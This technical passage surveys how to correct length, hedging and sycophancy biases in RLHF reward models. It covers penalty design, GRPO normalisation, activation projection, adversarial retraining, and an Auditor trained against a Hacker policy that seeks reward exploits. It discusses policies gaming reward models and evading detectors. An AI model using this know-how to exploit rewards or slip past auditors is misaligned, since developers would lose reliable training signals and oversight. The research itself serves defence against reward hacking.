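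Real developers can't fill in the quality column. If they could, regressing the reward on quality and length together would give a weight of exactly 0.5 for length. The rule that Papadatos and Freedman used needs only the spreads of the reward and length, which are 1.08 and 2.11 under the reference policy. It gives $\lambda = 0.39$ and an expected quality of 0.79. This is a good result, but it depends on the size of the bias. If the reward model had no length bias, the rule would still give $\lambda = 0.13$, and expected quality would fall from 0.82 to 0.81. The rule matches the penalty to the reward's total spread, but the penalty should depend on how much of that spread the feature causes.

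The alternative is to try several values and measure the results. *The Overthinker's DIET* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. In this line of research, an automatic checker rewards correct answers, and developers penalise length because long working takes a lot of compute to generate. Before training, the model solved 48.6% of problems across five maths benchmarks and used an average of 10,280 tokens per response.

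| Penalty strength | Problems solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.0% | 5,988 |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 3,349 |
| 1.0 | 39.2% | 2,194 |

Doubling the penalty strength from 0.5 to 1.0 removed about a third of the remaining tokens but lowered accuracy by eight percentage points. This corresponds to the falling side of the four-response example. A correctness checker doesn't reward length, so a length penalty has no bias to remove and can't produce the rise in the same way.

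### Thresholds, caps and prompts

A linear penalty rewards the policy for every token it removes, however short the response already is. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, found that such a penalty drove reasoning models to extremely short responses and made training unstable. They replaced it with a cost that is zero up to a budget of $B$ tokens:

$$S(x,y) = \max\left\{\frac{L(y)-B}{B},\ 0\right\}$$

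where $L(y)$ is the length of the response. A response of 1,500 tokens and one of 500 both cost nothing under a budget of 2,000, while one of 3,000 costs $0.5\lambda$. The algorithm DAPO, a variant of GRPO, also uses a graduated penalty above a threshold, according to Yang and colleagues. A harsher method that they describe, ThinkPrune, gives no reward at all to a response over the limit and tightens the limit from one round of training to the next.

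In the four-response example with $\lambda = 1$, penalising only length above 2 gives an expected quality of 0.98, compared with 0.60 for the linear penalty. A is not penalised, B and C are penalised heavily, and below the threshold the reward model's bonus for length still helps A against D. This works because the threshold is exactly the length of the best answer. If the penalty starts above 5 instead, B is not penalised and expected quality is only 0.64. The developer therefore has to set the threshold correctly as well as $\lambda$, and the zero point of $S$, which makes no difference under a linear penalty, now matters. For the sycophancy probe, a threshold would stop the reward from rising as answers became ever more contrary.

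Capping the penalty keeps one extreme response from dominating an update. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, give correct answers +1 and wrong answers −1, subtract a penalty for length above a target, and clip the result to the range from −1 to 1. A wrong answer already has the minimum score, so extra length can't lower it. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer three times the target length also scores −1, and making it even longer doesn't lower its score further. A cap can defeat the penalty's purpose, because all responses past it receive the same penalty. In the four-response example at $\lambda = 1$, capping the linear penalty at two points gives A, B and C the same penalty. B and C then keep their lead over A, and expected quality is 0.47, worse than with no penalty.

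Liu and colleagues limit $\lambda$ itself instead. Their task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they set the maximum at

$$\Lambda = \frac{B}{L_{\max}-B}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the longest response that training allows. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, $\Lambda = 1$. A correct answer at the maximum length then scores zero, so no correct answer scores below a short wrong one. RLHF has no equivalent ceiling, because a reward model's scores have no fixed value for "correct".

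*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) curves the penalty in the other direction, so that each extra token adds less when the response is already long. With a square root, for example, going from 100 to 200 tokens adds 4.1 to $S$, while going from 10,000 to 10,100 adds 0.5. The idea is that very long responses are more often attempts at hard problems, which need the space. Length is a crude measure of difficulty, and this method would also penalise long padding lightly.

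A penalty can depend on the prompt more directly. Chen and colleagues multiply its strength by the share of sampled responses that are correct, so the penalty is full for problems the policy always solves and zero for those it never solves. In another version, the strength stays fixed but the threshold rises with the failure rate. Varying the strength gave 49.9% accuracy at 5,723 tokens, and varying the threshold gave 48.6% at 5,657. Both nearly halved the length without losing accuracy. *CODA* (2026) describes a related penalty that applies only when the success rate is high enough, and warns that this penalty may still trade accuracy for brevity. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) lets the user choose the length by training with tags such as "[Response Length: LONG]" in the prompt, each with its own penalty.

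Open-ended prompts have no success rate, so a developer using RLHF could instead vary $\lambda$ by type of prompt. Some methods multiply the reward by a factor instead of subtracting a penalty.

### When GRPO rescales the reward

All of this assumes that the policy trains on $R'$ itself. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability:

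$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R'_i - \mathrm{mean}(R')}{\mathrm{std}(R') + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero and is tiny, $10^{-9}$ in *AutoRule*'s implementation.

Suppose that three responses have equal rewards and lengths of 100, 110 and 120 tokens. Their penalised rewards are $10\lambda$ apart, with a standard deviation of $8.16\lambda$. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$, so the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The result is the same for $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 10$, and also for lengths of 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 tokens. Even a penalty that the developer thought negligible therefore determines the whole update for this prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per prompt, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward,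 so $\lambda$ matters only if it changes which response scores higher.

Chen and colleagues worked out the general case. Let $\sigma_o$ be the spread of the original reward within the group and $\sigma_S$ the spread of the penalty score. If the two are roughly independent, each unit of $S$ changes the advantage by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\sigma_o^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_S^2}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\sigma_S = 0.3$, and a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the expression is 0.20 when half of the responses are correct ($\sigma_o = 0.5$). When all are correct, $\sigma_o = 0$ and the expression is $1/\sigma_S$, or 3.33, nearly seventeen times as large. It is also 3.33 when all the responses are wrong, which is where a developer might least want to discourage longer working. The penalty keeps its intended weight relative to correctness within each group, but its effect is distorted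 between prompts, because groups whose responses differ only in length produce updates as large as groups whose responses differ in correctness.

A reward model seldom gives two responses exactly the same score, as an answer checker often does, but when its scores are close together, a small penalty can dominate in the same way. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports an extreme case with language models acting as agents over many steps. The experimenters added a shaping term whose total over a run was bounded, yet they measured advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9 after normalisation. Changing $\lambda$ had a clear effect only when the shaping term's spread was comparable to that of the other small penalty in the reward.

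Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by normalising the original reward and the penalty separately and combining them afterwards:

$$\hat{A}_i = \hat{A}_{o,i} - \lambda\,\hat{A}_{S,i}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the three responses above now get advantages of +0.12, 0 and −0.12. In their experiments, this gave higher accuracy at a given length than normalising the sum, and their full method did not reach reasonable performance without it. However, a one-token difference in length still counts as much as a hundred-token difference if it is the only difference within the group.

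Dropping the division preserves the size of the differences. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a modified GRPO that does this, but its gradients are noisier. The change seems particularly suitable for RLHF because a reward model's scores contain noise, and dividing tightly clustered scores by their spread magnifies it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when training used a Bradley–Terry-style reward, and made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

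A developer can also discard groups in which every answer is correct, as *APR* (2026) does, so that answers in a group never differ in reward only because of their length. But this removes the prompts on which shortening answers is safest, since the policy already solves them.

None of these changes affects the subtraction of the group's mean, which has its own side effect. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that when 15 of 16 responses are correct, a correct answer of above-average length may get a negative advantage. The average reward for correctness is then 15/16, so a correct answer is only about 0.06 points above average before the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 points per hundred tokens, its advantage becomes negative if it is more than about 60 tokens longer than average. If only half the responses were correct, the threshold would be 500 tokens. The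 paper proposes choosing a penalty strength at which a response with the top reward and average length never has a negative advantage. A linear penalty always meets this condition, because a response of average length receives exactly the average penalty. The condition is useful mainly for other designs, such as the paper's own method, which rescales the reward.

Sometimes the algorithm itself causes the extra length. Standard GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller correction per token than a short one. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* lists this among the distortions that the modified version removes. A developer who sees responses growing should check for this distortion before attributing the growth to the reward model, since a length penalty would only hide it.

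### Adjusting λ during training

A fixed $\lambda$ may suit the policy at the start of training but not later, when its responses have changed. Several methods let the developer choose a target length instead and adjust $\lambda$ to reach it. After each step, Liu and colleagues compare the batch's average length $\bar{L}$ with the budget:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(\lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar{L}}{B} - 1\right),\ 0,\ \Lambda\right)$$

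The step size $\eta$ controls how fast $\lambda$ moves. If responses average 2,500 tokens against a budget of 2,000, $\lambda$ rises by $0.25\eta$. If they average less than the budget, $\lambda$ falls, and when it reaches zero the policy trains on the original reward alone. The penalty on each response starts only above the budget, but the update to $\lambda$ uses the plain average length. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), which applies the same kind of rule to models that reason about video, explains that a thresholded length score is flat below the target, so it gives no signal for lowering $\lambda$ once the policy is within budget.

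Liu and colleagues trained two small reasoning models in this way. The first model's accuracy on maths benchmarks fell from 51.1% to 50.3%, while its responses shrank from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens. GRPO without a length penalty gave 48.4% accuracy with 3,484 tokens, and a method with a fixed penalty gave 47.2% with 3,277 tokens. The second model lost about two points of accuracy, but it also lost about two points when trained using GRPO without a length penalty.

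Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, training the same models with a constant and an adaptive $\lambda$.

| Model and target length | Original model | Constant λ | Adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1%, 15,727 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

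The adaptive version produced shorter and more accurate outputs in the first two cases. In the third, the two versions barely differed and both lost more than five points, which suggests the target was too tight for this model. The comparison used only one constant value in each case, so a better constant might have matched the adaptive version.

With an adaptive rule, the developer chooses the target instead of $\lambda$. In the four-response example, the reference policy's average length is 2.4. A rule that held the trained policy to that average would settle at $\lambda \approx 0.48$, where expected quality is 0.82. This works because quality and length are almost uncorrelated under the reference policy. A target of 1 would raise $\lambda$ to about 0.94 and lower expected quality to 0.64, yet this would still meet the rule's criterion because the average length would match the target.

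Chen and colleagues instead vary the penalty in a cosine cycle between zero and full strength, which gave higher accuracy than a constant penalty but somewhat longer responses. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises $\lambda$ while the policy's accuracy is above a reference level and lowers it when accuracy is below that level. This is closer to what developers want, since it responds when the penalty starts to do harm. In RLHF, though, there is usually no accuracy to monitor. The reward model's score is a poor substitute, because a reward model that favours length will score shorter responses lower even if their quality hasn't changed. Developers would need to collect separate judgements of quality repeatedly during training.

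## Removing a feature inside the reward model

To use a feature penalty, the developer has to supply the feature's score $S$, choose $\lambda$ with the right sign, and assume that the bias is linear in $S$. Changing the reward model itself can remove some of these requirements. This is most useful when the developer doesn't know the size or direction of the bias. It also helps when the same reward model will select best-of-N samples or filter training data, because the correction is part of the model. But the developer needs access to the model's activations and, for the heavier methods, has to retrain it. A developer who can only query the reward model for scores has to subtract a penalty instead.

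### Projecting out one direction

The lightest method, which Fein and colleagues call mechanistic reward shaping, leaves the weights alone and edits one vector. Let $h$ be the final layer's activations at the last token of the response, from which the reward head computes the score. The researchers collect examples with the feature and examples without it, average the activations of each group, and take the difference, scaled to length one:

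$$p = \frac{\bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-} \rVert}$$

They then edit the activations of every new response before these reach the reward head:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The number $p^{\top}h$ measures how far the response lies along the direction $p$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes that component completely, which is called null-space projection. To remove several features, the researchers first make their directions perpendicular, so that the edit doesn't subtract any shared component twice.

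For length, the two groups were correct solutions to the same maths problems, one group verbose and the other concise. For hedging, they were the same answers with and without an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure".

Most reward heads are linear, so that $R = w^{\top}h + b$. The edited score is then

$$R' = R - \alpha\,(w^{\top}p)\,(p^{\top}h)$$

This is a feature penalty with $S = p^{\top}h$ and $\lambda = \alpha\,w^{\top}p$. The projection therefore closely resembles Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty, except that the reward head determines the penalty's strength and sign. If the head rewards the feature, $w^{\top}p$ is positive and the edit lowers the score, whereas if the head penalises the feature, the edit raises it.

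Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first along $p$, and that $w = (0.5, 1)$ and $b = 0$. A long answer at $(4, 1)$ scores 3.0 and a short one at $(1, 2)$ scores 2.5. With $\alpha = 1$, only the second coordinate affects the score, so the long answer scores 1.0 and the short one 2.0. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the scores become 0 and 1.75, and the model has the opposite bias because the weight on the first coordinate is now −0.25.

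With a linear head and $\alpha = 1$, the two groups of examples get exactly the same average score, because the difference between their average activations lies entirely along $p$. Only the averages are guaranteed to match, so the reward model can still favour length on some prompts and penalise it on others. The edit also doesn't distinguish the feature from other differences between the groups, so if the verbose solutions are also clearer, it removes the reward for clarity too.

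### Results for length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues tested the length projection on the school maths questions where they had found biases both for and against longer answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model scored the correct answer above a wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before → after | Verbose correct answer, before → after |
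|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, did well only when the correct answer was long. Once the projection removed its bias towards length, it did no better than guessing. The other four models penalised long correct answers. The projection recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of them, but the small gain in Skywork-Llama-8B was not significant. The same method therefore corrected biases of opposite sign, which a length penalty with a fixed $\lambda$ can't do.

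All five models also scored hedged answers too low. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. After the projection, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. But a reward model that ranks the answers correctly should still prefer the correct answer without a hedge, and the projection weakened that preference too. On school maths, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the unhedged version in 100% of cases before the projection and 74% after.

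The third bias was positional, meaning that the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on whether the correct option was A, B, C or D. For DeBERTa on school maths, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. It hardly changed for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (17.2 to 16.0) or Skywork-Llama-8B (7.6 to 7.7).

To check for side effects, Fein and colleagues ran the edited models on RewardBench 2. Mean accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, both with the length projection alone and when they removed length, position and hedging together. Their statistical test rules out a loss of more than five points, but that margin is generous, since it is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points with the length projection.

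Best-of-N selection is closer to how developers use a reward model. For open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, the researchers built a new length direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 prompts. They used each edited reward model to choose among 64 responses to each of 512 other prompts. The edit reduced the average magnitude of the within-prompt correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04. The researchers also compared each edited model's choices with those of the unedited model, using a win rate statistically adjusted for length. Four edited models had win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's was 46.2%, significantly worse than no edit.

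On school maths, the projection raised the mean accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, a badly biased model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other models, which were already good, each changed by at most 0.2 points. A published correction that estimates a single length trend over all prompts and subtracts it from the scores lowered mean accuracy to 61.2%. This favours the projection over a penalty that relies on pooled correlations. It doesn't show that the projection beats a penalty tuned within prompts, since with a linear head the projection is itself a penalty.

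### How much to remove

The factor $\alpha$ matters most when the direction carries useful information. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should give the highest score to "high" on questions it gets right and to "low" on questions it gets wrong. The table gives the correlation between the top-scoring label and correctness after they removed the directions for the three labels.

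| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it for the two Llama-based models, which were better calibrated to begin with and so had more room to get worse. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the correlation nearly disappeared in the four newer models, as expected when the edit leaves half of a direction's contribution with its sign reversed. The reward head supplies a default strength, but the developer still needs questions with known answers to check whether it is right.

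### Why sycophancy resisted the projection

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that the reward model answered correctly and added a suggested answer from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it on 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of these questions.

The researchers then built a direction from answers that agreed with the user and answers that disagreed, and removed it. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, AllenAI-Llama-8B gave in to wrong suggestions 36% of the time, down from 50%. But on questions it got wrong on its own, it accepted a correct suggestion only 37% of the time, down from 83%. On school maths, it gave in to wrong suggestions more often (89%, up from 76%) and accepted correct ones less often (28%, down from 96%).

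The direction represented agreement in general, some of which the reward model needs. Papadatos and Freedman had the same problem when their first probe classified all agreement as sycophantic, and they changed the training examples. To check whether better examples could have worked here, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones. Its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. A similar classifier separated verbose from concise solutions with an AUC of at least 0.84, and of nearly 1 in the four newer models. So no single direction in the final layer reliably identifies agreement with wrong suggestions. This isn't surprising, because telling the two kinds of agreement apart requires knowing the right answer.

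Fein and colleagues put a second bias in this class. Reward models slightly favour or penalise responses that resemble the writing of particular language models. The correlations average about 0.1 but reach 0.37 for responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers argue that this style is too entangled with content for one global direction to remove.

### Retraining with the feature labelled

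If the final layer doesn't separate the feature from what people want, the developer can retrain the reward model so that it does. ODIN (2024), an early design of this kind described in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), deals only with length. The reward model has two linear heads, one for quality and one for length, and reinforcement learning uses only the quality head. The length head is meant to absorb the part of the annotators' choices that length explains. ODIN needs no labels beyond a length count. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports that, in a later comparison on maths problems, ODIN raised accuracy at predicting preferences from 67.9% to 68.8%.

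Wang and colleagues' own method works for any feature that the developer can label. It sorts responses into bins by the feature, for example by length, and adds a term to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) + \lambda_{\text{dist}} \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

$P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are by finding the function, within a chosen family, whose average differs most between them. The term is zero when rewards have the same distribution in every bin. Unlike a penalty on correlation, it also penalises cases where long answers have the same average reward as short ones but a wider spread.

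A test of this method used 1,727 questions in which the user proposes the correct answer but sounds unsure. The phrase "Yes, you are right." preceded the chosen response with 80% probability and the rejected one with 20% probability. After PPO against an ordinary reward model, the policy was sycophantic on 92.7% of test prompts, judged by the presence of the phrase in 50 sampled responses to each prompt. The rate was 62.6% with the added term and 19.8% with a variant that applies the term separately to the chosen and rejected responses.

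This gap probably arises because the pooled version penalises even a perfect reward. Suppose a reward model ignores the phrase and gives every chosen response 1 point and every rejected one 0. Since 80% of the responses with the phrase are chosen, their average reward is 0.8, while responses without it average 0.2. The pooled term penalises this difference as bias, even though the difference is zero within the chosen responses and within the rejected ones.

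The separate version relies on the experimenters having added the phrase after the choice. In real data, length may have influenced the choice. A short answer that won despite its length probably had some other merit, so even a perfect reward would differ between short and long winners. Wang and colleagues want a reward that stays the same when only the feature changes, and they acknowledge that equal distributions are necessary but not sufficient for this.

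PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, handles several features at once. Besides the penalty on squared pooled correlations, its loss contains a measure of how similar the two responses in a pair are in the listed features:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

$$K = \sum_j a_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \Phi_j(x,y_c) - \Phi_j(x,y_r)\rVert^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

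Here $\Phi_j$ is the score for feature $j$, the weights $a_j$ add up to one, and the width $\omega_j$ sets how large a difference must be to count. $K$ is 1 when the responses match on every feature and close to 0 when they differ greatly on all of them. In a matched pair, the chosen response therefore needs a score lead that is larger by $\lambda_1$ to reach the same loss as in a pair with $K$ near 0. For example, suppose $\lambda_1 = 1$ and the chosen response scores one point higher. If the pair differs greatly in length and tone, the loss is 0.31 and its gradient with respect to the score difference has size 0.27. If the pair matches, the loss is 0.69 and the gradient has size 0.5. Training thus gives more weight to comparisons that the listed features can't explain.

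The developer needs a scorer for each feature, such as a simple count or a language model judge. Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy on preference data that differs from the training data, and policies that rely less on the listed features.

### Gradient reversal without feature labels

CausalRM, proposed in *Factored Causal Representation Learning*, needs only the preference data, whereas all the previous methods need someone to name the feature. Its encoder maps the language model's representation $h$ of a response to two shorter vectors. The first, $z^{c}$, has 128 numbers and is supposed to hold what matters for the reward. The second, $z^{nc}$, has 512 and is supposed to hold everything else. The reward head uses only $z^{c}$.

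The training objective combines four kinds of loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \big(\lambda^{c}_{\text{KL}}\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda^{nc}_{\text{KL}}\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}}\big) + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss for rewards computed from $z^{c}$. The two KL terms penalise each vector for departing from random noise, which limits how much information it can carry. They are unrelated to the KL penalty on the policy. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared error when a decoder reconstructs $h$ from both vectors, which encourages $z^{nc}$ to hold information that doesn't fit into $z^{c}$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss of an adversary, a small extra head that predicts the annotators' preference from $z^{nc}$.

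The reward head minimises the preference loss, the decoder minimises the reconstruction error and the adversary minimises its own loss. The encoder and the language model beneath it minimise the whole expression, in which the adversary's loss has a minus sign, so they increase that loss. A gradient reversal layer between $z^{nc}$ and the adversary allows all these parts to be trained in one ordinary update. The layer passes $z^{nc}$ forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the update that trains the adversary to predict better also trains the encoder to make those predictions worse. Training the reward model for maths took 6.5 hours with these additions, compared with 6.2 without them.

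The experimenters trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on maths and on dialogue, then trained policies against them with PPO. The table compares CausalRM with a standard reward model, first on test data similar to the training data and then on other benchmarks. The last row uses the sycophantic phrase, which appeared more often on chosen responses in training but equally often on chosen and rejected responses in the test.

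| Accuracy (%) | Standard, similar data | CausalRM, similar data | Standard, other benchmarks | CausalRM, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting preferences, maths | 67.9 | 70.1 | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| Predicting preferences, dialogue | 70.6 | 72.3 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| Policy's answers after PPO, maths | 67.8 | 74.0 | 83.1 | 89.6 |
| Predicting preferences, dialogue with phrase | 59.2 | 70.6 | 53.9 | 61.2 |

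In maths, the policy's gain is much larger than the reward model's. The policy's advantage over GoalRM, the strongest competing method, is smaller, at 1.5 points on similar data and 1.1 on other benchmarks. In dialogue, a language model judge preferred the CausalRM policy in 54.8% of comparisons and the standard policy in 12.1%, with the rest tied.

The phrase lowered the standard model's score by 11.4 points on similar data and CausalRM's by only 1.7. CausalRM also did better than ODIN (66.7%) and the MMD penalty (67.1%), although both of those methods had labels for the phrase.

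The experimenters sorted correct maths solutions into bins by length and measured how much the average reward varied from bin to bin. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. These averages pool solutions to different problems, so they don't show whether CausalRM rewards short and long correct solutions to the same problem equally.

A more direct test replaced only the correct final answer in a solution with a wrong one. CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model. This is good evidence that CausalRM's reward follows correctness more closely, but the test doesn't show whether it ignores other features.

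The experimenters also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the adversary, accuracy in maths fell by 3.1 points on similar data and 4.1 on other benchmarks, and the variation across length bins rose from 0.03 to 0.13. Without reconstruction, the two accuracies fell by 1.6 and 2.5 points. Removing both KL terms lowered accuracy the most, by 9.7 and 11.0 points in maths and by 24.6 points on the similar dialogue data with the added phrase. The KL terms limit the information in the two vectors, so this limit seems to matter more than the adversary.

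### What the adversary should predict

CausalRM's adversary predicts the preference from $z^{nc}$, the part that the reward ignores. If it fails, $z^{nc}$ contains nothing that helps to predict preferences, but $z^{c}$ may still contain length, flattery and anything else that correlates with the annotators' choices. An encoder could even put everything into $z^{c}$ and fill $z^{nc}$ with noise. The adversary would then fail completely, and only the KL and reconstruction terms would penalise this solution.

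The opposite design has the adversary predict the feature from the part that the reward uses. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction of $\phi$ from $z^{c}$ is $\mathbb{E}[\phi \mid z^{c}]$. If even the best adversary can do no better than always guessing the mean, this expectation is constant, and for any reward $r(z^{c})$

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(z^{c}), \phi\big) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(r(z^{c}),\, \mathbb{E}[\phi \mid z^{c}]\big) = 0$$

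So the output of a reward head on top of $z^{c}$, linear or not, cannot correlate with the feature on the training data. But the developer has to name and label the feature.

The two designs would behave differently if the sycophantic phrase were the only clue to the annotators' choices, again with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Predicting preferences from the phrase gives a loss of 0.37, and guessing gives 0.69. The encoder's total below is the preference loss minus $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ times the adversary's loss, leaving out the other terms.

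| Adversary | Where the encoder puts the phrase | Preference loss | Adversary's loss | Encoder's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts preference from $z^{nc}$, $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 0.05$ | $z^{c}$ | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Predicts preference from $z^{nc}$, $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 0.05$ | $z^{nc}$ | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Predicts phrase from $z^{c}$, $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 1$ | $z^{c}$ | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
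| Predicts phrase from $z^{c}$, $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 1$ | $z^{nc}$ | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

With CausalRM's adversary, both losses push the encoder to put the phrase in $z^{c}$, where it affects the reward, and raising $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ only strengthens this incentive. With an adversary that predicts the phrase, the encoder does better by keeping the phrase out of $z^{c}$ when $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ is above 0.46.

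This makes CausalRM's good result on the phrase hard to explain. The adversary helped, since accuracy on that test fell by 3.3 points without it, but the objective doesn't explain why. The KL terms may have favoured broader signals of quality, though storing a single phrase takes very little information. The paper proves that the method's division can recover the true causes of the reward, but the proof assumes, among other things, that $z^{c}$ has the same distribution in every environment the data come from. Nothing in the loss enforces this, and the training data don't label environments.

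Like the pooled MMD term, an adversary that predicts the feature also removes aspects of quality that correlate with it, such as completeness when complete answers tend to be longer. The developer can limit this by giving the adversary each response's difference from the average for its prompt and, where an answer key exists, by training the adversary separately on correct and incorrect answers.

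The guarantee also requires an adversary strong enough to find the feature. Fein and colleagues removed the single direction that best separated verbose from concise solutions in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, but a new linear classifier still told the two apart with an AUC of 0.77. After adversarial training, a developer can run the same check by freezing the reward model and training a larger predictor to recover length from $z^{c}$. If it succeeds, the adversary was too weak.

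## Training a detector against a policy that looks for exploits

The probes and predictors described so far learn from responses that developers collect before they train the policy. High accuracy on those responses is weak evidence that a detector will stay accurate during policy training, because the policy moves towards responses that were rare or absent in the detector's training data. Optimising against a detector can also favour behaviour that the detector misses.

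One remedy is to keep refitting the detector, as the experimenters did with the scorer in the imitation experiment described earlier. But refitting requires new labelled examples throughout training, and the policy has to learn from a reward that keeps changing. Another remedy is to look for exploits in advance by training a second policy to find responses that the reward model overrates. Developers then use these responses to improve either a detector or the reward model.

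### The Hacker and the Auditor

Adversarial Reward Auditing, the method of Beigi and colleagues, uses the exploits to train its detector, the Auditor. The opposing policy, the Hacker, starts as a copy of the language model that the researchers will later train. They train it using PPO, with a KL penalty, on the reward

$$R(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(h)$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations from which the reward head computes its score, and $A(h)$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is good and not an exploit. The logarithm is zero when $A = 1$ and falls steeply as $A$ approaches zero. With $\lambda_A = 0.5$, a response loses 0.35 points at $A = 0.5$ and 2.3 points at $A = 0.01$. The Hacker therefore gets the most reward for responses that have both a high score and an $A$ close to 1.

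The Auditor is a neural network with 25 to 50 million parameters. Unlike a linear probe, it can detect combinations of activations that don't lie along one direction. Its loss combines a cross-entropy term, which trains it to predict the label "genuine" or "exploit", with a contrastive term, which groups its internal representations by label. The contrastive term is meant to help it recognise exploits that differ somewhat from those it has seen.

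The genuine examples are responses that annotators preferred. The current version of the method also checks them against ground-truth metrics, a step missing from the first version, published in February 2026. This matters because preferred responses often contain the spurious feature too. If annotators like padding, an Auditor trained on unchecked examples learns to classify padded answers as genuine. However, the check requires a way to measure true quality, such as hidden tests for code, and most open-ended prompts have none.

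The exploit examples come from the current Hacker and from a buffer of up to 1,000 earlier responses. A response enters the buffer only if it scored highly and the Auditor accepted it. When the buffer is full, the researchers remove the examples that the Auditor now detects easily, so the buffer holds mostly examples that the Auditor still misses.

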